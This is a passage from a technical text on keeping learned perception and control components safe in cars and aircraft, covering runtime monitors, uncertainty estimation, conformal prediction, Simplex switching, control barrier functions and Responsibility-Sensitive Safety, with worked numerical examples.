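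A modular system's perception network is also too large to verify, which weakens the critics' argument against end-to-end designs. The network's readable outputs make testing and diagnosis easier, but they do not prove that it works correctly. For now, an end-to-end design is easier to defend if its planner demonstrably uses readable intermediate results and a separate, simpler system checks the final path before the car follows it.

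## Detecting inputs the model cannot handle

A network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead produces an estimate for every image, even when mud covers the lens. Engineers cannot prove such a network correct or test it on every input it will receive, so they add a runtime monitor, a component that checks another component's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation. The monitor should raise an alarm when the network's output should not be trusted, early enough for the vehicle to slow down or hand over control.

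### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. Others try to detect wrong outputs directly. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers often confuse these two aims. A pedestrian detector trained on summer images may still find people in winter coats, in which case an alarm would be unnecessary. It may also miss an ordinary pedestrian in an ordinary street, and a monitor that looks only for unusual images will not catch the error.

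The survey recommends judging monitors by whether they catch the model's wrong outputs. By that measure, an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers found that most out-of-distribution detectors raised many false alarms and missed many errors. Unusual inputs are easier to detect than errors because a monitor can compare inputs with the training data. While the car is driving, the monitor has no correct output to compare with the model's, so it can only look for signs of an error.

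### Why a network's confidence misleads

The obvious warning sign is the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each label and usually turns the scores into percentages with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a network gives an image scores of 4 for "car", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bicycle", the softmax function converts them into 93.6 percent confidence in "car". Softmax makes the results positive and makes them add up to one, but it doesn't relate them to how often the network is right. If all three scores double, the confidence in "car" rises to 99.7 percent. In a simple ReLU network without constant terms, doubling every pixel value doubles the scores, so brightening an image far beyond any in training would raise the confidence.

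Engineers check calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, by grouping test outputs with similar confidence. If 1,000 detections have a confidence of about 90 percent and only 800 are right, the network is overconfident. A common correction divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax step. Engineers choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on data kept out of training. For example, dividing scores of 4, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in "car" from 93.6 to 73.6 percent without changing which label ranks first.

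To be useful, a forecast must be calibrated and also sharp, meaning that its stated uncertainty is small when it can be. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, give the example of a forecaster who states the same chance of rain every day. If the figure matches the yearly average, the forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

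Valentin and colleagues trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway in a camera image and to predict a standard deviation for each coordinate, typically about one pixel. The network was slightly overconfident, and they estimate that increasing each standard deviation by about 20 percent would correct this on their validation images. They warn that the network may still be severely wrong and highly confident on out-of-distribution images, the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

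### Noise and missing knowledge

A network can be uncertain because the image lacks information (aleatoric uncertainty) or because its training data did (epistemic uncertainty). A pedestrian 150 m away at dusk may cover only a few blurred pixels. Driving closer would recover the lost detail, but more training data would not. A horse-drawn carriage in bright sunlight is clearly visible, but a network that was never trained on one may be unable to identify it at any distance.

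An ensemble can help separate them. Engineers train, say, five networks from different random starting weights and run all five on each image. For the blurred pedestrian, each network might put the chance of a person at around 50 percent. For the carriage, the five might put the chance of an obstacle at 95, 90, 50, 10 and 5 percent. The average is 50 percent in both cases, but the disagreement in the second suggests missing knowledge.

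Five networks need about five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation to train, runs one network several times with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary. It still needs several runs per image. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, and the faster approximations either still need too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

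### Checking inputs before the network uses them

The simplest monitors compare current conditions with the operational design domain (ODD). Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They assumed that other instruments supply the aircraft's position and attitude. The monitor checks that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, no more than 4 degrees to either side of the approach line, and within limits on descent angle, roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify rules like these as they would conventional software. The ODD also required clear daylight and good weather, but the monitor could not check the weather because the dataset did not record it.

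Checking visibility is harder, as a US investigation of Tesla shows. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras and has a monitor that should detect when glare, dust or other obstructions degrade their view. In March 2026 NHTSA began an engineering analysis of the system in 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that the agency had linked nine incidents, one of them fatal, to possible failures of this monitor. Tesla's analysis found that an updated monitor might have affected three of them. NHTSA's wording, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, covers both failures to detect degraded visibility and alerts that came too late for the driver to react.

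Other input monitors learn what normal images look like. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in every training image. They then set limits for each property that excluded the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1 percent. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if any property falls outside its limits. It can detect fog or a failing camera, but would probably miss a cow on the runway, which would hardly change any of the four properties.

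SafeML, a family of monitoring methods, compares the whole distribution of new data with that of the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to traffic signs in a simulated convoy of automated vehicles. This version uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the training values were 100, 120 and 140 and the new ones were 60, 90 and 120, the values would have to move by 40, 30 and 20, so the distance would be the average, 30.

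Some distance arises by chance, so the monitor repeatedly resamples the data. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the distance is at least as large as the observed one. The monitor flags the sign as unreliable if the p-value is 0.01 or less in the red, green or blue channel. If the p-values are accurate, this rule flags between 1 and 3 percent of ordinary images.

An auto-encoder can detect changes that such statistics miss. This second network learns to compress and rebuild training images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues caution that the auto-encoder may generalise differently from the network it monitors and so add its own bias.

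### Checking inside the network

The layers of a network convert an image into features, numbers that represent what the network has extracted from it. A monitor can record the features of the training images and raise an alarm when those of a new image lie too far away. Plain distance is misleading because some features normally vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

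d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the new image's feature vector, μ is the average feature vector in training, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. Suppose two uncorrelated features both average 5, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image with features (7, 5) has a Mahalanobis distance of 2, which is unremarkable. An image with features (5, 7) is the same Euclidean distance from the average, but its Mahalanobis distance is 20.

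Dario and colleagues used a faster method. They collected the features of the network's correct detections, grouped similar ones, and drew a box around each group, spanning the lowest to the highest value of every feature. A detection whose features fall outside all the boxes triggers an alarm. Because the boxes are built from only correct detections, they describe where the network works, which is closer to the aim of catching wrong outputs. Choosing which layer to monitor is difficult. Ferreira and colleagues found that the best choice varies between datasets and that researchers have no settled guidelines for making it.

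### Comparing outputs with sensors, geometry and earlier outputs

A monitor can also compare the network's output with data from other sources. If the camera network labels an area as empty road and the lidar measures a solid object there, at least one of them is wrong. A second camera can reveal missed objects in the same way. These comparisons work for position and shape, but lidar can do little to confirm whether a speed limit sign shows 30 or 80.

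Valentin and colleagues compared their network's output with the known shape of the runway. Their monitor finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four runway corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. It divides each remaining error by the network's stated standard deviation and adds the squares of the results. The corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two independent checks remain. If the errors follow the expected bell curve, a sum above 9.2 should occur by chance only 1 percent of the time.

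In one case the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No real viewpoint could produce that combination of corners, so the sum rose far enough for the monitor to reject the result. Adding the same 184 m error throughout the validation set gave sums clearly separate from the normal ones, but the test covered only this type and size of error. If all four corners shift together in a way that matches another viewpoint, they fit perfectly and the monitor cannot detect the fault.

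The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to reject faulty signals. Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* cautions that such methods are generally less suited to vision because there are few statistical models of how vision measurements fail. Engineers therefore have to make conservative assumptions to meet aviation requirements.

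A monitor can also check whether a network's outputs are consistent over time. If a network puts an aircraft 1 m left of the runway centreline and a tenth of a second later 3 m right of it, the aircraft would have had to move sideways at 40 m/s. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) expresses such checks in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the offset returns below 1 m within three seconds". The simulated aircraft in the paper had two networks with different weaknesses, and the monitor could switch to the one better suited to the situation. Further rules prevented it from switching rapidly back and forth. Checks over time catch flickering and jumps, but they don't catch a network that misses the same obstacle in every frame, because its outputs are consistent.

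### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's past errors into a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Engineers take n calibration cases that the network did not train on and calculate a score sᵢ for each, such as the error of a distance estimate in metres. They choose a permitted error rate α and find the threshold

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of s₁, …, sₙ

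where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 cases and a permitted error of 10 percent, (99 + 1) × 0.9 is 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 4 m and the network estimates that a vehicle is 60 m away, the range is 56 to 64 m.

If the new case resembles the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the network works or whether its errors follow a bell curve.

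The range in this example is always 8 m wide, so its width cannot trigger an alarm. Dividing each error by the network's uncertainty estimate before ranking makes the width vary. If the 90th score is then 1.8, an estimate of 2 m gives a range of ±3.6 m, and an estimate of 10 m gives ±18 m. The monitor can raise an alarm when the range is too wide for safe braking.

The guarantee holds on average over all cases. Suppose 90 percent of images show clear weather and 10 percent show fog. Ranges that contain the true distance in 95 percent of the clear images and only 45 percent of the foggy ones still meet the 90 percent target overall. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog if they have enough foggy data and the car can recognise fog. The guarantee also requires new data to resemble the calibration data, so it no longer holds when, for example, a manufacturer fits a different camera.

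A small permitted error rate also requires many calibration cases. The formula gives a finite range only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which is 9,999 cases for an error rate of one in 10,000 and nearly a billion for one in a billion. Successive video frames don't help much because they are too similar to count as separate cases.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

At 10 frames a second, even a monitor that wrongly rejects only 1 percent of good frames raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Researchers often report how many bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95 percent of good ones. At the same frame rate, that setting would give about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

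Real errors are also rare. If a detector errs on 3.6 frames an hour and a monitor catches 95 percent of those errors, only about one in a hundred alarms would correspond to a real error. A driver warned at every alarm will soon ignore them all, and a car that reacts to every alarm will brake repeatedly for no reason.

The monitor raises fewer false alarms if it responds only after three suspicious frames in a row. The reduction is limited because false alarms cluster, just as detection errors do. If they were independent, their rate would fall to 0.01³ × 36,000, or 0.036 an hour, which is one every 28 hours. If instead half of all falsely flagged frames are followed by another, the 360 frames falsely flagged each hour form 180 runs, a quarter of which last at least three frames, so the car still gets 45 false alarms an hour.

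Requiring three suspicious frames in a row also delays the response to real problems. A monitor that flags every bad frame responds 0.2 seconds later than it would after a single frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time. If the monitor catches each bad frame with a probability of 80 percent, independently, it takes 4.8 frames on average to flag three in a row, compared with 1.25 frames to flag one. The added delay then averages about 0.35 seconds, or 5 m of travel. Requiring three suspicious frames out of five would shorten the delay but let through more false alarms.

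### The 2026 landing study

Dario and colleagues measured how much three types of monitor help. They trained a small detection network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an output as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true runway boxes was at least 70 percent of their combined area. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images.

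They added the ODD monitor, the image-statistics monitor and the feature-box monitor. The first three columns below give their results as percentages of all test images, and the last column is calculated from those three.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
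| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Feature boxes | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and feature boxes | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors roughly halved the number of wrong outputs that got through, but they rejected 41 percent of all images, and the remaining outputs were only slightly more reliable than before. Rejecting 41 percent at random would have caught errors on 8.2 percent of all images, compared with 9.7 percent for the monitors. Only the feature boxes did much better than chance. The network was wrong on 38 percent of the images they rejected, compared with about 22 percent for each of the other two monitors, which is close to the network's overall error rate.

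This is a less serious criticism of the ODD monitor, because its purpose is to keep the system within the conditions its designers intended. The result shows that this network was unreliable inside the ODD and not much less accurate outside it.

The researchers then degraded the test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. Four of the 15 results show the range, again in percentages of all images:

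| Corruption | Network wrong | Errors missed by image statistics | Correct outputs rejected by image statistics | Errors missed by feature boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 |
| Mild random noise | 31.9 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 28.0 |
| Strong random noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 |

The image-statistics monitor missed no errors on noisy images because it rejected almost every image, including the 68 percent that the network handled correctly under mild noise. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare. Camera failures may be rare, but fog is common at some airports. The monitor missed most of the errors caused by frosted blur, evidently because the blur changed the four image properties too little. The researchers conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too much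 of the time for safety-critical use. They tested separate images, so the results don't show how much checks over time would help.

### Shared blind spots

Critics of runtime monitoring object that a monitor can fail on the same inputs as the network it checks. If a network produces the same features for a pedestrian under a reflective blanket as for empty road, a monitor that uses those features will not flag the input. Under strong noise, the feature boxes in the landing study missed 94 percent of the network's errors. An ensemble trained on one set of labels has the same weakness.

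One reply is that a monitor has an easier task than the network, because it can detect that an image is full of noise without finding the runway. The image-statistics monitor caught the noisy images without any representation of runways. Another reply is that a monitor can use information that does not come from the network, such as lidar or the known geometry of the runway. Such a monitor can still depend partly on the network. The geometry check of Valentin and colleagues divides errors by the network's uncertainty estimate, so it becomes less sensitive if that estimate is too high.

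An independent monitor has no information about the network, so it rejects many unusual inputs that the network would handle well. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend combining monitors of different types. Their three monitors together caught 9.7 percentage points of errors, close to the 10.2 expected if each missed errors independently of the others. This is only weak evidence that the monitors don't tend to miss the same errors, because two of the three rejected images almost at random, which would make their misses nearly independent anyway.

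For a safety calculation, engineers need to know how often the monitor misses the network's errors. Suppose the network is wrong on one frame in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1 percent of a standard set of unusual images. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one undetected error in a million frames. But if the monitor misses half of the network's actual errors, the rate is one in 20,000.

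## Limiting a learned component with simpler verified parts

A runtime monitor only raises an alarm, so another component has to act on it. Engineers can also use a simpler component, which they can verify, to keep the machine within safe limits without checking whether the network is right. This component allows any command that keeps the machine within those limits. On a wide, empty road, for example, a network can choose a poor path without endangering anyone, so the simpler component has to correct only the commands that would bring the car too close to something.

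### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers try out new control software on a running machine without endangering it. The new software, called the complex controller, performs well but is unverified, and today it is often a neural network. A backup controller runs beside it that is usually less efficient but simple enough to verify. Verified switching logic decides which of the two controls the machine.

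Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can then retrain or replace the complex controller without verifying the protection again. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller. If the backup had to take over from a network once every four hours and failed one time in 1,000, the machine would still fail about once every 4,000 hours.

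The switch must also happen early enough for the backup to keep the machine safe. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The switching logic must therefore keep the machine in recoverable states, from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. It does this by handing over control while the backup can still keep the machine safe from every state it could reach before the next check.

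### When to switch: a tank

Suppose a network controls the flow into a tank whose level must never exceed 5.0 m. The backup closes the inlet valve, which takes 20 seconds. In the worst case the level rises by 0.02 m a second until the valve is fully shut, so it climbs another 0.40 m after the switch. The logic checks the level once a second, which allows a further 0.02 m before it can act. The switch must therefore come by

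5.0 − 0.40 − 0.02 = 4.58 m.

At a reading of 4.57 m, the network may continue because the level can reach at most 4.59 m by the next check and 4.99 m by the time the valve has closed. At 4.59 m, waiting another second could let the level reach 5.01 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general calculation, in which designers shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks.

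The limit depends on what the engineers know about the equipment. If the gauge can read 0.05 m too low, they have to switch at 4.53 m. If tests establish that the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the level rises by only 0.20 m during closing and the limit moves up to 4.78 m. The network can then operate up to a higher level, but the safety argument depends on how the valve closes as well as how long it takes.

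### Keeping the backup out of reach

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the complex controller, the backup and the switching logic share a computer, an operating system crash stops the backup too. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the backup and the switching logic on a separate chip, which malware in the complex controller cannot alter.

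In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) divided one chip with a hypervisor, a program that gives each operating system an isolated share of the hardware. They tested the design on a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. A small neural network controlled the motor, with a conventional controller as the backup.

The pendulum's state x consists of two angles and two speeds. The researchers approximated the recoverable states by an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where P is a matrix calculated for the backup controller. The backup takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control to the network once xᵀPx falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds stops the controllers from alternating rapidly. The switching logic also takes control away if the network's answer is late. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the backup steadied it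 and then returned control.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their logic departs from the switching rule by checking the current state instead of the next one. A single bad command could therefore carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They accepted this because computing time was short (the slowest of 10,000 measured control cycles took 3.976 ms of the 4 ms available), the ellipsoid was conservative and the problem never arose in their experiments. Without a check of the next state, the rule no longer guarantees that the pendulum stays recoverable, though this may be good enough for a laboratory pendulum.

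### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Runtime assurance is the general term for architectures in which a verified mechanism overrides or adjusts an unverified controller's commands. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes F3269, a practice for using runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The first edition built on Simplex, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the second also allows filters that adjust commands instead of switching controllers.

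The practice allows for several backups, such as ones that avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. These can conflict when an aircraft needs two of them at once. If the backups are separate, the switching logic can deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, but the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace while it climbs away from the ground. An integrated backup can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies every limit, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

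The system with the longest record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, supervises human pilots. It continuously predicts the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up at 5 g, and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a safety margin, meets the terrain on its map. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

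According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, developers had flown 103 test flights of Auto GCAS by 2010, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would establish with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in 560 recoveries fails, which is within the range of SIL 2. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. This is good evidence for the architecture, but the conditions were favourable because the ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance.

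### Control barrier functions

A switch to full braking or a 5 g pull-up is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. Engineers define a function h(x) that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, and they require every command u to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

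If the tank had a valve that responded instantly, h could be the remaining height, 5.0 m minus the level, and u the rate at which the level rises. With α = 0.1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.1 × (5.0 − level). At 4.9 m, the level may rise by at most 0.010 m per second. The filter would pass a network command of 0.008 unchanged and reduce a command of 0.015 to 0.010.

In general, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the network wants:

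minimise ‖u − u_network‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x).

For many machines, a computer can solve this within each control cycle. Finding h is the difficult part. For the real valve, h has to account for how far the valve is open and how long it takes to close. For a car approaching a wall, h has to subtract the braking distance from the distance to the wall. For an aircraft with many interacting motions, engineers may be unable to write a suitable formula.

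Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided this by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, usually a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest margin to any limit during the simulated manoeuvre serves as h. Their filter then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

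λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. When λ is 0.5, a pilot command of 3 g and a backup command of 1 g give the aircraft a command of 2 g. The constant β determines how early the blending begins.

The filter was tested on a modified F-16 in September 2024. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, pilots tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and descend through a floor at 18,700.

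Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, but in the g-force test the measured load exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g. They attribute the overshoot to the delay between the command and the aircraft's response. Their mathematical model includes a delay but does not predict the overshoot, so a proof about the model needs an extra margin before it applies to the aircraft. The flights tested the filter with a human pilot, so they don't show how it would perform with a neural network at the controls.

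### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Other road users move as they choose, so one approach is to calculate every position that each vehicle could reach. In the design tested in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the backup takes over when the car's set of reachable positions overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. In dense traffic these sets soon overlap, because any driver could swerve at any moment.

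Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the worst physically possible behaviour with the worst reasonable behaviour. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its minimum following distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking one can reasonably expect. The rear car accelerates at a throughout its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b or harder. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond in this way until the gap is safe again.

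Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The required gap is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 m. If the rear car can also count on braking at 8 m/s², the gap falls to about 19 m. With cars 5 m long, a lane could carry about 1,280 cars an hour at the longer gap and 4,490 at the shorter one. The choice of braking figures therefore largely determines the trade-off between safety and traffic flow. A 79 m gap also encourages other drivers to cut in, and the rear car then has to slow down to restore it.

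RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with poor visibility. Its designers proved that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules. A car that follows them can still be hit by a road user who does not, which is why the name refers to responsibility.

### FAME: monitors generated from written rules

The methods above limit a machine's motion. FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), which Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present, limits a network's outputs. Engineers write a requirement in temporal logic, for example:

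always (distance < 30 m and pedestrian → within 0.1 s, confidence > 0.8).

Software then translates the formula into a small monitoring program. This avoids hand-coding mistakes and restores part of the chain of evidence, because a reviewer can trace the monitor back to a written requirement.

Yang and Wang tested one such monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checked a rule that the detector's confidence must be above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames while a pedestrian is within 30 m. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, and it used less than 0.1 percent of the detector's computing time.

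These numbers are small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for 29 out of 31 is wide, from about 79 to 99 percent. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent of runs, which would allow about two false alarms an hour if each run lasted one minute. Yang and Wang also describe how a car could brake or switch to a backup after an alarm, but they report no test of this, so the results don't show whether the alarms came early enough to prevent a collision.

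Both missed failures occurred because the rule applies only to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, and in each run the detector confidently gave a pedestrian another label, such as "statue". Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never receive that label. A simulator can check this rule because it has the pedestrians' true positions, whereas a car on the road would need another detector to find them. FAME can ensure that a monitor faithfully implements a rule, but the paper's promise of "provable safety" also depends on adequate rules and accurate inputs.

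Yang and Wang suggest pairing an unverifiable network that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor built to ASIL B. This design is also harder to certify than their paper implies. ISO 26262 lets developers split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements, but both parts must then meet ASIL B independently. If the network cannot meet any ASIL, the monitor and the safe response must meet ASIL D without relying on it.

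### Why similar networks fail together

Another way to compensate for an unreliable component is redundancy, which means using several components for the same job, such as three computers whose majority result controls the machine. Because identical copies share every design mistake, engineers also use diversity, meaning components that differ in design or operating principle. Even diverse components can have a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several at once.

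Even a small share of failures with a common cause can make redundant parts much more likely to fail together. Suppose each of two emergency valves fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together once in a million demands. If 10 percent of the failures come from a shared cause, such as ice, both fail about once in 10,000 demands.

Giving the work to separate teams does not make failures independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. Across a million test inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs were harder than others.

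The same reasoning applies to neural networks. Suppose 1 percent of road scenes are hard, and any network trained on the available data has a 50 percent chance of failing on each hard scene and never fails on the rest. Each network then errs on 0.5 percent of all scenes. If the errors were independent, two networks would both err on 0.0025 percent. In fact they both err on a quarter of the hard scenes, or 0.25 percent of the total, which is 100 times as often. In general, if θ is the probability that a newly trained network fails on a given scene, two networks fail together with probability

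E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over all scenes and Var is the variance. The variance is never negative, so differences in difficulty can only make joint failures more common.

Giving a second network a different architecture or different random starting weights helps little if the difficulty comes from data that both networks share. Using a different sensor helps more because it has difficulty with different scenes, although thick fog degrades both cameras and lidar.

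### When the picture of the world is wrong

Verified limits work only if their inputs are correct. If a tank's level gauge sticks at 4.2 m, below the shutoff level, the logic never closes the valve. A Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) controller keeps the correct distance from every object on its list, but even if it is provably correct, it may still hit a pedestrian whom the detector missed. This dependence on inputs is the main limitation of the approach, since the National Academies expect that learned perception will never be perfect.

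One approach is to give the backup its own sensor and process the data without machine learning. Nesti and colleagues did this in their second trial, with a small rover driving along a corridor. The network used lidar to steer, and a camera detected the end of the course, but the backup used only lidar distances. As the rover approached an obstacle, the backup capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it.

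When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one 100 ms lidar cycle. In another run, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, but the backup slowed it near the walls, and it finished the course without hitting them.

A road car is a harder case than the rover. The rover covers at most 0.3 m in one lidar cycle, whereas a car at 30 m/s covers 3 m and needs to detect obstacles much farther away. Lidar can detect a solid object in the lane, but simple distance checks cannot distinguish a child at the kerb from a post. Spray from a lorry may also look like an obstacle.

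Designers can go further and require positive evidence that the road is clear. The car may then drive only at speeds from which it can stop within the distance its sensors have confirmed to be empty. With 60 m of clear road, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the limit is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. With 30 m, it is about 49 km/h. A missing lidar return now slows the car instead of counting as empty road. The car will also slow for puddles, because they can reflect the beam away. The rule does not protect someone who steps into the clear space at the last moment.

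Uncertainty estimates help only with objects the network has detected. If conformal prediction puts the vehicle ahead at a distance of 56 to 64 m, the controller can use 56 m. But conformal prediction gives no range for a vehicle the network has missed. Independent checks can support a strong claim about large, solid objects in the car's path, but much of the rest of driving still depends on learned perception.

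### The price of caution

Every margin reduces performance. In the tank example, the top 8 percent of the tank's height is unusable while the network is in control. On the rover, Nesti and colleagues made the safety zones at the sides smaller than those in front, because larger side zones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor 2 m wide.

People may also switch off a system that intervenes too often. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In 1995 the developers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from these tests that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the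 last possible moment, so the system gives up some safety margin to make pilots more willing to leave it on.

A better choice of fallback manoeuvres can recover some of the lost performance. A car whose only fallback is braking must keep farther from an obstacle than one that can also change lanes. The filter in *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback manoeuvres in parallel and selects one that stays safe while leaving the main controller as much freedom as possible. In simulations that included sudden changes in road friction, it failed less often than filters with a single fallback. It also ran on a rover among pedestrians.

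Even a well-tuned filter may prevent collisions but leave the vehicle unable to finish its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters mainly check collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres, and do not check whether the vehicle has enough energy or time left to reach its remaining checkpoints. For example, a delivery robot that keeps giving way to people could run out of battery halfway across a road.

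## Reducing function in steps and reaching a safe state

A delivery robot that runs out of battery halfway across a road stops in a dangerous place. To prevent this, its designers have to decide in advance which functions the robot should shut down when something goes wrong, in what order, and where it should stop if it has to shut them all down.

### Degraded modes

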